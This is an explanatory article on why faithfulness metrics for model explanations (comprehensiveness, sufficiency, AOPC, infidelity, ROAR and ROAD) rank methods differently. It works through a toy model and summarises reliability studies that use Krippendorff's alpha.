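# Why faithfulness metrics for model explanations disagree, and how the metrics are tested

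## What faithfulness metrics compute and how two of them can disagree

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly. A neural network that classifies a photograph or a film review runs its input through thousands or millions of learned numbers, and following that arithmetic step by step doesn't reveal a reason for the output. Explanation methods take a model, an input and the model's output and produce something short enough for a person to inspect. Different methods often produce different explanations of the same output. Faithfulness metrics are formulas or procedures that score how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and they are meant to help people choose between explanations. But the metrics often rank the same explanations in different orders, and researchers disagree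 about what that means.

Most of the dispute concerns two forms of explanation, feature attributions and rationales. A feature attribution gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) an importance score. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input value, along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results. A rationale selects a set of features, such as four words or a sentence, without scoring them. Keeping only the k highest-scoring features of an attribution turns it into a rationale, and several metrics for rationales are applied to attributions this way.

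*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Many papers call this "fidelity". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions and found papers that use the same name for different quantities, as well as papers that use different names for the same quantity.

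Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how sensible people find an explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers the network computes internally when it combines words) matched the human markings better than LIME's scores did (0.417 against 0.280, out of a maximum of 1). But deleting the words LIME scored highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting the words with the most attention (0.187 against 0.129). A clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence needs a faithful explanation, because one that is only plausible could mislead.

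Nobody can look up how much a word mattered to a large network, so faithfulness metrics test an explanation by changing the input, measuring how the model's score changes, and comparing that change with what the explanation implies.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model that scores how positive a short review is. It looks for three phrases, a, b and c. The score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if a or b is present, and rises by 0.3 if c is present:

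$$f = 0.1 + 0.5\,[a \text{ or } b] + 0.3\,[c]$$

| Phrases present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The review to explain contains all three phrases, so its score is 0.9. The model is fully known, and its only complication is that a and b are redundant, because either one adds the full 0.5 and the other then adds nothing.

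### Metrics that delete or keep the important features

DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair of metrics for rationales. Write f(x) for the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, x∖R for the input with the rationale R deleted, and f(R) for the model's score on the rationale alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(R)$$

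Higher comprehensiveness is better, because deleting features that influenced the prediction ought to lower the model's confidence. Lower sufficiency is better, because a good rationale ought to hold the score up by itself. (The naming is unfortunate: a rationale that suffices has a low sufficiency score.)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two one-phrase rationales of the toy review, {a} and {c}, in opposite orders. Deleting a leaves b and c, and the score stays at 0.9, so {a} has comprehensiveness 0. Keeping only a gives 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Deleting c lowers the score to 0.6, so {c} has comprehensiveness 0.3, and keeping only c gives 0.4, so its sufficiency is 0.5. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, the first metric favors {c} and the second favors {a}. They disagree even though the model is fully known and both metrics are computed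 correctly.

The reversal happens because a and b are redundant. If the model simply added 0.25 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.3 for c, a rationale's comprehensiveness would equal the total weight of its phrases, and its sufficiency would equal the total weight of the phrases left out. The two scores would always sum to 0.8, so the rationale with the higher comprehensiveness would always have the lower, better sufficiency. The two metrics can disagree only when features interact, as they often do in neural networks.

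A ranking disagreement is any case in which two metrics, or two runs of one metric, order the same explanations or explanation methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues define a strict version for metrics, in which F and F′ are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model score and input, there are two explanations e and e′ of the same output such that F scores e as more faithful and F′ scores e′ as more faithful. A tie under either metric does not count. To show how easily this happens, they built one scoring function over four on/off features and three attributions of the same output. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (defined below) each ranked a different attribution first. The function's score never falls when a feature switches on, so the disagreement does not depend on a strangely behaved model.

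Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree on trained networks. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, simple gradients and LIME on all seven datasets. On five of them, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness while attention beat gradients on sufficiency. For the film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and attention scored 0.129 (higher is better), while on sufficiency gradients scored 0.112 and attention scored 0.097 (lower is better). This disagreement may not mean much, because the sufficiency gaps in those five cases are only around 0.01, DeYoung and colleagues give no error bars for them, and both metrics rank the same method first on every dataset (LIME on six, gradients on the other).

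### Metrics that follow a ranking

A rationale metric needs a cut-off for how much of the input counts as the rationale, and the choice can change which phrases score best. In the toy model, the single phrase {c} has higher comprehensiveness than {a}, but among two-phrase rationales {a, b} scores 0.5 and {a, c} only 0.3. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. They then also averaged scores over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

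They took the averaging idea from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective score for heatmaps, which are attributions drawn as pictures. Their procedure orders the regions of an image from most to least relevant according to the heatmap, destroys the regions one after another in that order, and records the classifier's score after each step. A good ordering makes the score collapse early. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after k steps and L for the number of steps, the area over the perturbation curve is

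$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. In their experiments each step replaced a 9 × 9 block of pixels with random values, for 100 steps, which covers about 16 per cent of the image. They used 5,040 images per dataset and repeated the process ten times to damp the randomness. Among the three heatmap methods they compared, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and shares it out among the pixels, had the largest area on all three datasets.

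This order of removal is called most relevant first. The procedure can also remove the least relevant pixels first. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) explains that the score should then fall slowly if the heatmap is accurate, so a small area is the good result in this case.

The two directions can contradict each other, for example when we compare the rankings "c, a, b" and "a, c, b" (most important first) by deleting all three toy phrases one by one.

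| Ranking | Scores, most relevant first | AOPC (higher is better) | Scores, least relevant first | AOPC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.325 |
| a, c, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.275 |

The ranking "c, a, b" does better under most-relevant-first removal, and "a, c, b" does better under least-relevant-first removal. Deleting from the top of the ranking resembles comprehensiveness, which gives no credit for phrase a while b remains, because b makes up for its removal. Deleting from the bottom resembles sufficiency, because the top-ranked phrases stay in longest, and a keeps the score up better than c does.

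Decision-flip metrics ignore the size of the drop and record only whether the model changes its answer. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, describe both common versions. The "most informative token" version, which they credit to Chrysostomou and Aletras, removes the single highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word) and returns 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it does not. The "fraction of tokens" version, from Serrano and Smith, removes tokens in order of importance until the class changes. For an input of $l$ tokens it returns

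$$\text{DFFOT} = \min \frac{k}{l} \ \text{ such that removing the top } k \text{ tokens changes the class}$$

or 1 if the class never changes. Lower is better.

If the toy model answers "positive" when its output is 0.5 or above, removing any one phrase doesn't change the answer, so the first version gives every ranking a 0. Under the second version, where lower is better, the ranking "a, b, c" scores 2/3 because the answer flips after two removals, while "c, a, b" scores 1 because the flip takes all three. Most-relevant-first AOPC, where higher is better, gives the better score to "c, a, b", at 0.35 compared with 0.325 for "a, b, c".

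Chan and colleagues opened their study with an example from a real classifier. They used four methods to explain its prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked word omission (the drop in probability when one deletes a word) first and LIME last, while the fraction-of-tokens metric ranked LIME first and word omission last. Both metrics ranked the other two methods in the same order. This single example doesn't show how often such disagreements happen.

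### Metrics that test the scores themselves

The metrics so far use only an attribution's ranking by importance. The remaining two treat its numbers as predictions of how far the model's score will fall. Two standard attributions of the toy review will serve as examples.

Leave-one-out attribution, also called occlusion, deletes each phrase on its own and assigns it the resulting drop in score. Deleting a or b alone doesn't change the score, and deleting c lowers it by 0.3, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0.3).

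Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players of a team. It adds the features to an empty input one at a time, notes how much each one raises the score on arrival, and averages that over every order of arrival. For d features, with v(S) for the score when only the set S is present, the formula as Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, give it amounts to

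$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Phrase a comes before b in half of the orders, where it adds 0.5, and it adds nothing in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25, and so is b's. Phrase c always adds 0.3. The attribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which sums to 0.8, the difference in output between the full review and the empty one.

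Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues defined, fixes a subset size n, resets many subsets S of that size to a baseline, and correlates the summed attribution of each subset with the drop in the model's score:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n} \left( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\ f(x) - f(x_{[S = \text{baseline}]}) \right)$$

They sample the subsets at random, because all but very short inputs have too many to try them all, and they acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate. The result also depends on the subset size. In the toy model with n = 1, both attributions have a correlation of 1. The Shapley scores are too high for a and b, but correlation ignores scale and offset, so the error does not affect it. With n = 2, both attributions have a correlation of −1. Removing a and b together lowers the output by 0.5, and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.3,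 yet both attributions give {a, b} the smallest sum. Three subsets are too few for a meaningful correlation, so the size of the swing is exaggerated, but the direction of the change is real.

Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error, so that the size of the scores counts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a random perturbation I, which one subtracts from the input:

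$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[ \big( I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 \right]$$

The first term is the drop the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual drop. Lower values of the metric are better. For the toy review, a phrase is represented by 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. I is then a list with a 1 for every deleted phrase, and the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted phrases' scores.

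Suppose first that the perturbation deletes one phrase at a time, each with equal probability. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.3. Leave-one-out predicts them exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Shapley scores worse because it is off by 0.25 on both a and b, which gives an infidelity of (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0)/3, or about 0.042.

Suppose instead that the perturbation deletes all three phrases at once, and the actual drop is 0.8. Leave-one-out predicts a drop of 0.3, so its infidelity is (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. Shapley predicts 0.8, so its infidelity is 0. Shapley scores better here, with the same metric, model and input.

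Yeh and colleagues had proved the general result behind this, which gives the attribution with the least infidelity for each distribution of perturbations. When the perturbation removes one feature at a time, occlusion is optimal. When it moves the whole input to the baseline in one step, an attribution is optimal if its scores, weighted by the size of the move, sum to the full change in the model's output, a property called completeness. A particular weighting over subsets of different sizes makes the Shapley value optimal, and vanishingly small changes to single features make the plain gradient optimal. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because a single framework contains many existing methods. It also means that the choice of perturbation largely determines which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, says more broadly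 that researchers measure faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways".

No choice of perturbation is plainly the right one. The all-at-once test is weak because any three numbers that sum to 0.8 pass it, including (0.8, 0, 0), which gives the third phrase no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods that satisfy completeness pass such a check trivially. The one-at-a-time test rewards an attribution that gives a and b no credit, although they jointly account for more than half the score. Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem. If the perturbation picks uniformly among all seven non-empty sets of phrases, Shapley has an infidelity of about 0.036 and leave-one-out about 0.071. No attribution could reach 0, because the single deletions require a score of 0 for both a and b, while the joint deletion requires their scores to sum to 0.5. One number per feature cannot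 describe a model with an "or" in it, so the choice of perturbation determines which errors a metric overlooks.

Every real test also has to choose what replaces a deleted feature. The toy model doesn't need a replacement because a phrase can simply be absent, but a pixel always has some value. Bhatt and colleagues list several candidates: a baseline where the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, or values from a generative model. Samek and colleagues used random noise, reasoning that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues delete whole squares rather than scattered pixels, because most of what a scattered pixel showed can be inferred from its surviving neighbours.

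### Reliability and validity

Tomsett and colleagues judged the metrics using two concepts from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under consistent conditions, and valid if it measures the property it is meant to measure.

A valid metric must be reliable. Suppose a metric fills deleted pixels with random values, and the same heatmap for the same image and the same model scores well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. The heatmap is exactly as faithful on both days, so at least one of the scores is wrong, and a metric that returns wrong scores that often does not measure faithfulness. (Reliability comes in degrees, and averaging over repeated draws improves it, which is why Samek and colleagues ran theirs ten times.)

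Inconsistency can rule a metric out, but a consistent metric may still fail to measure faithfulness. Samek and colleagues also reported the compressed file size of each heatmap in kilobytes, as a rough gauge of its complexity. File size is consistent, since measuring the same file twice gives the same number. But it would be worthless as a measure of faithfulness because computing it doesn't involve the model, and a heatmap unrelated to the network could have the smallest file.

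Reliability is also easier to test than validity, because anyone can check it by repeating a measurement. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a true test of validity would need the correct heatmap for comparison, which is what the explanation methods are trying to estimate.

The infidelity reversal counts as unreliability if deleting one phrase and deleting all three are two ways to measure the same property. If they measure different properties, both results may be valid. Much of the argument over faithfulness metrics is about this distinction. Tomsett and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the metrics are unreliable and that their rankings of explanation methods should not be trusted. Other researchers blame the test procedure, especially the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, and expect better procedures to remove the disagreement. Chan and colleagues compare the metrics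 by diagnosticity, the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations as better, which they estimate by comparing real explanations with random ones. Related tests check whether a metric's scores stay stable under harmless noise and change under real disruption. A stricter view is that a metric can be trusted only if it has been tested on models whose workings are known beforehand. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the metrics in one common form and argue that they measure different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

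## The view that the metrics are unreliable instruments

Papers that propose an explanation method usually report one average faithfulness score per method and treat the method with the best average as the winner. Tomsett and colleagues distrusted this practice. Earlier papers had left out how much the scores varied from image to image, and mostly hadn't explained their choice of fill-in values. An average isn't enough for someone choosing a method, who needs the ranking to hold on new images, or for someone making a decision from a single heatmap, who needs to know whether that heatmap is faithful.

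Metrics could be checked against correct heatmaps, so Tomsett and colleagues tried to make some from simple generated images. This worked only for very simple models, whose results did not resemble those of larger ones. They therefore used reliability tests from psychology, which also measures things whose true values can't be observed directly, such as anxiety.

### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues compare evaluating explanation methods to having several psychologists each give the same patient the same battery of tests. The neural network is the patient, the explanation methods are the tests, and each image is a different psychologist, or rater, who administers the whole battery. The metric gives each test a numerical score. They call the analogy imperfect, but use it to choose three statistics to compute.

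| Kind of reliability | Question about a faithfulness metric | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does the metric rank the explanation methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Inter-method | Do images that score high with one explanation method also score high with the others? | Spearman correlation |
| Internal consistency | Do two metrics agree about which images a given method explains well? | Spearman correlation |

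(A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.)

Psychologists also use test-retest reliability, which is whether a score stays the same when the patient takes the same test again. Tomsett and colleagues set it aside because their explanation methods were deterministic and their network was fixed, so a second run would produce the same heatmap. But the same heatmap can get a different score if the metric uses random fill-in values or randomly sampled pixels.

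Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) measured this variation in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They scored the same 256 images 100 times with Sensitivity-n, which is essentially the faithfulness correlation that Bhatt and colleagues use, and 100 times with a version that deletes whole segments instead of scattered pixels. Random variation between repeats made up a much larger share of the variance for the original metric, especially on large images.

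### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff devised his alpha to measure how far human raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ranks were dealt out at random. Identical rankings give 1, random rankings give about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

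Suppose a metric ranks three explanation methods 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so $D_o$ is their average, 2/3. $D_e$ is the average squared difference over all 15 pairs that can be drawn from the six ranks pooled together (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Three of these pairs match, eight differ by one and four differ by two, so $D_e$ is (8 × 1 + 4 × 4)/15 = 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.667/1.6, or about 0.58.

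Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable, although "low" has no strict definition. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which used alpha on human ratings of explanations, sets the threshold for moderate agreement at 0.67 and for high agreement at 0.8. In the example, the same method ranks first on both images, but alpha is below both of these thresholds.

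When rankings have no ties, alpha is closely related to the average Spearman correlation $\bar\rho$ between the rankings on two images. For N images and M methods,

$$\alpha = 1 - (1 - \bar\rho)\,\frac{NM - 1}{NM}$$

In the example, $\bar\rho$ is 0.5, and the small-sample correction of 5/6 raises alpha to 0.58. With thousands of images the correction becomes negligible, so alpha measures how similar the rankings on two randomly chosen images are on average.

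### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues kept the experiment narrow so that differences between models and datasets wouldn't obscure the behaviour of the metrics. They trained one convolutional network to 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They scored explanations for all 10,000 test images.

Two of the four explanation methods, gradient × input and SHAP (a version that approximates Shapley values by backpropagation), give pixels positive or negative scores, while sensitivity analysis and deep Taylor decomposition give only positive scores. The fifth entry was an edge detector, which draws outlines that look like a heatmap but ignores the network, so a metric should rank it last.

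Tomsett and colleagues tested AOPC in both removal orders, deleting up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, and a single-pixel correlation that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed under the name "faithfulness". This correlation matches the faithfulness correlation with a subset size of 1. Tomsett and colleagues ran every metric with two fill-in values, the dataset's average colour and a random colour.

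None of the alphas reached 0.65.

| Metric | Average colour, edge detector included | Random colour, edge detector included | Average colour, four methods only | Random colour, four methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
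| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Even the best value, 0.48, overstates how consistently the metric ranks the four real methods. A metric that always put the edge detector last and ranked the other four at random would get an alpha of 0.5. Without the edge detector, the best value is 0.37. That is roughly how well the rankings on two images agree if the first method on one image is third on the other, the second and third each move up a place, and the fourth stays last.

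Inter-method reliability was higher for some metrics. The average correlation between explanation methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for most-relevant-first AOPC, and only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel correlation (both without the edge detector). I would not read much into the high values, because some images lose their classification as soon as anything is deleted, and every heatmap gets a large AOPC on those images, whatever its quality.

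The average scores gave the most damaging result. Under most-relevant-first removal, gradient × input came first with the average colour as fill-in, and SHAP came first with random colours. Under least-relevant-first removal, the order reversed for both fill-in values: the edge detector scored best, followed by deep Taylor decomposition, and gradient × input came last. A metric that scores an outline of the image above every explanation of the network is at least partly measuring something other than faithfulness.

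Internal consistency was also poor. Across images, the single-pixel correlation metric correlated with most-relevant-first AOPC at 0.00 (for SHAP) to 0.34 (for sensitivity analysis), and with least-relevant-first AOPC at −0.09 to −0.22. The two AOPC orders correlated with each other at 0.11 (for the edge detector) to 0.77 (for SHAP). Even AOPC scores that used the same removal order but different fill-in values correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

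Under least-relevant-first removal, a lower AOPC is better, so any metric that agrees with that version should correlate negatively with it. Tomsett and colleagues do not mention flipping any signs. If they didn't, the slightly negative correlations indicate weak agreement, and the 0.77 for SHAP is the worst result, because the images on which SHAP scores best under one removal order tend to be those on which it scores worst under the other.

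### Why the removal orders gave opposite rankings

Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two causes, one of which is the fill-in value. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, such as sky. Replacing those pixels with the average colour removes little that the network needs, so the network's score barely falls and both heatmaps do well under least-relevant-first removal. Replacing all the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast without removing it, so most-relevant-first removal does little damage and the same heatmaps do badly. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and using them improved both heatmaps' results under most-relevant-first removal.

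The other cause is negative importance scores. For gradient × input and SHAP, "least relevant first" meant deleting the pixels with the most negative scores first, rather than those with scores closest to zero. Negative pixels are supposed to count against the predicted class, so deleting them should raise the network's score. But the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the test images, so its score on those images could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than random deletion, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or below.

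These explanations show that the metrics respond to things unrelated to faithfulness, such as the network's initial confidence. But they also suggest that the reversal is systematic, so a better procedure might correct it.

### How much a low alpha proves

Alpha counts every difference between images as an error by the metric, but a network may process a frog differently from a truck, so SHAP may really be the more faithful method on one and the less faithful on the other. Tomsett and colleagues compare rankings instead of raw scores because they accept that images vary in difficulty, but rankings can also change for good reasons. They found that scores depended on the class, with heatmaps of frogs doing better than average under most-relevant-first removal and worse under the opposite order.

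*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) explicitly assumes that a reliable metric ranks explanation methods consistently across videos, though nobody has shown that a perfect metric would do so. The study found that versions of the removal metric ranked explanation methods for video classifiers inconsistently, and that randomly generated maps sometimes beat real ones. It then scored each metric by the average Spearman correlation between its rankings on different videos, giving more weight to videos on which more methods beat a random map.

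Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. If four methods were equally faithful, a perfect metric would order them by chance differences and get an alpha near 0. Adding a clearly unfaithful method raises alpha, as the edge detector did for most-relevant-first AOPC. A metric that ranked the same one of four methods first on every image but ordered the other three at random would get an alpha of 0.6 and fail the usual threshold, even though most users care about which method is best.

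Then there is averaging. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.13, averaging over 100 images gives a reliability of about 0.94. So a low alpha is compatible with a stable ranking on the dataset as a whole, and the confidence intervals around Tomsett and colleagues' average AOPC scores were very narrow. But a low alpha does undermine any claim about a single new image.

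Averaging does not reduce the disagreement between metrics, however. The two removal orders still gave opposite rankings after 10,000 images, and another 10,000 would only confirm this. That reversal is a stronger reason than the alphas to distrust the metrics.

Tomsett and colleagues used one model and one task, and they present their results as an illustration that the metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. They add that the model, explanation method and metric are so tightly coupled that it is very hard to tell which one causes the inconsistency. They advise running the same checks on one's own data and model, and never relying on a single metric.

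### Later uses of the tests

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, with 14 explanation methods, eight image datasets and 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics again had low alphas. In an example of how to choose metrics for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they required an alpha of only 0.3 and still had to discard some metrics. Alphas were mostly highest on the two datasets of small greyscale images. On larger images, the metric with the highest alpha was one that pastes in a patch designed to fool the network and checks whether the heatmap highlights the patch. With this metric, the experimenter knows what changed the network's answer.

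Gevaert and colleagues found more agreement than Tomsett and colleagues in two comparisons. Versions of one metric with different fill-in values mostly agreed, with correlations on ImageNet from 0.54 to 0.92. Scores from the two removal orders had strong negative correlations, which Gevaert and colleagues read as redundancy. As they define the scores, a negative correlation means agreement, so the reversal on CIFAR-10 may not be typical. Correlations between different kinds of metric were still low.

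They also compared two related methods image by image. Under most metrics, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images, so it was still the worse choice for at least one image in five. On MNIST, DeepSHAP lost to DeepLIFT on a majority of the handwritten digits.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, applied the protocol to a larger network, ResNet-50, with 12 methods, eight metrics and five datasets. For photographs of cars, a metric that darkens the regions the heatmap marks as unimportant had an alpha of 0.61. Its mirror image, which darkens the important regions, had 0.07. A third metric, which unblurs one patch at a time, had 0.53. All three are below 0.65. (The aim of the study was to raise these values by training the network differently, with mixed success on this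 dataset.)

Low internal consistency has also persisted. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric, although some of the others agreed moderately with one another.

Metrics that delete nothing are the exception. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. A heatmap for the target class should put its positive importance on the two target photographs. Their precision metric is the share of positive importance that falls on them. They computed alpha for eight explanation methods on two networks.

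| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

So whether a metric reaches the threshold depends on the network and on how easily that network tells the classes apart. Fresz and colleagues also tested six related metrics on the four methods that give negative scores. On ImageNet, the alphas for all seven metrics ran from 0.49 to 0.85 with ResNet50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 with VGG11, and they conclude that the metrics are reliable in most cases. The ranking of the methods still differed from metric to metric.

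Some of the highest alphas are suspicious. On the mountain dogs, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98, while precision had only 0.24 for the same four methods. Sensitivity is the positive share of all the importance, positive and negative, on the target photographs. One of the four methods, B-cos, hardly ever gives negative scores, so it does well on sensitivity wherever it puts its importance. That probably explains the near-perfect consistency more than any difference in faithfulness does.

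The inter-method test gave equally odd results. Correlations between explanation methods were mostly close to 0 on the cats and cars, and approached 1 for some methods only on the mountain dogs, where all the methods did badly. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation that put all its importance on a single pixel could get a perfect score on their metrics for every mosaic, and alpha would then indicate perfect reliability.

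## The view that better test procedures remove the disagreement

Tomsett and colleagues traced part of the reversal on CIFAR-10 to the fill-in value. This suggests that if the metrics aim at the right property but researchers run them badly, better-run tests should make the rankings agree. Most of the proposed repairs address how altered inputs differ from normal ones. A network trains on intact photographs or sentences, so a photograph with a few hundred grey holes is unlike anything in its training data. The network's score may then fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted pixels mattered little.

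*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes the early fixes to the test procedures as a sequence that starts with retraining, with each later fix addressing a fault in the one before it.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in 2019. The tester uses one explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top-scoring pixels, for example the top 10 per cent, with the dataset's average colour. The tester trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester repeats this for larger percentages and for every other explanation method. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, such images are normal inputs for it, so if its accuracy is still low, the deleted pixels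 must have carried information about the class.

Retraining did not make the two removal orders rank explanation methods alike. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested eight methods on CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, and three variants of each that combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. They ranked the methods at each percentage of deleted pixels. The rankings from deleting the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant pixels first had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 without retraining and −0.01 with it.

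They argue that the new network can predict the class from the shape of the hole. If the task is to tell whether an object is in the left or right half of an image, a good heatmap marks the object, the tester greys it out, and the new network learns that a hole on the left means "left". Accuracy stays perfect, which is the worst possible score for the heatmap when the most relevant pixels are removed first. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a worthless heatmap can get a perfect score if it leads the tester to delete from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other.

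Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the image after filling in. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask adds once the filled-in image is known.

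In the left-or-right task, with both classes equally common, the remaining background contributes 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. The third term is 0 because the hole is visible in the image, so the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. A fill-in that hid the hole completely would raise the third term to 1 bit and lower the total to 0, the correct value because the object is gone.

On real images, masks can leak a lot of information about the image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. For one explanation method, the network classified almost 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

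### Hiding the removal

ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, replaces the single fill-in colour with values that are harder to detect. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so Rong and colleagues set each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the deleted pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each value depends on the other, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the pattern, and scores the original network on these images without retraining it.

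Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network that fills in the missing region. The table shows the rank correlation between the two removal orders for each fill-in method, on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes.

| Fill-in | CIFAR-10, original network | CIFAR-10, retrained | Food-101, original network | Food-101, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
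| Noisy average of neighbours | 0.58 | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Generative network | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 | 0.32 |

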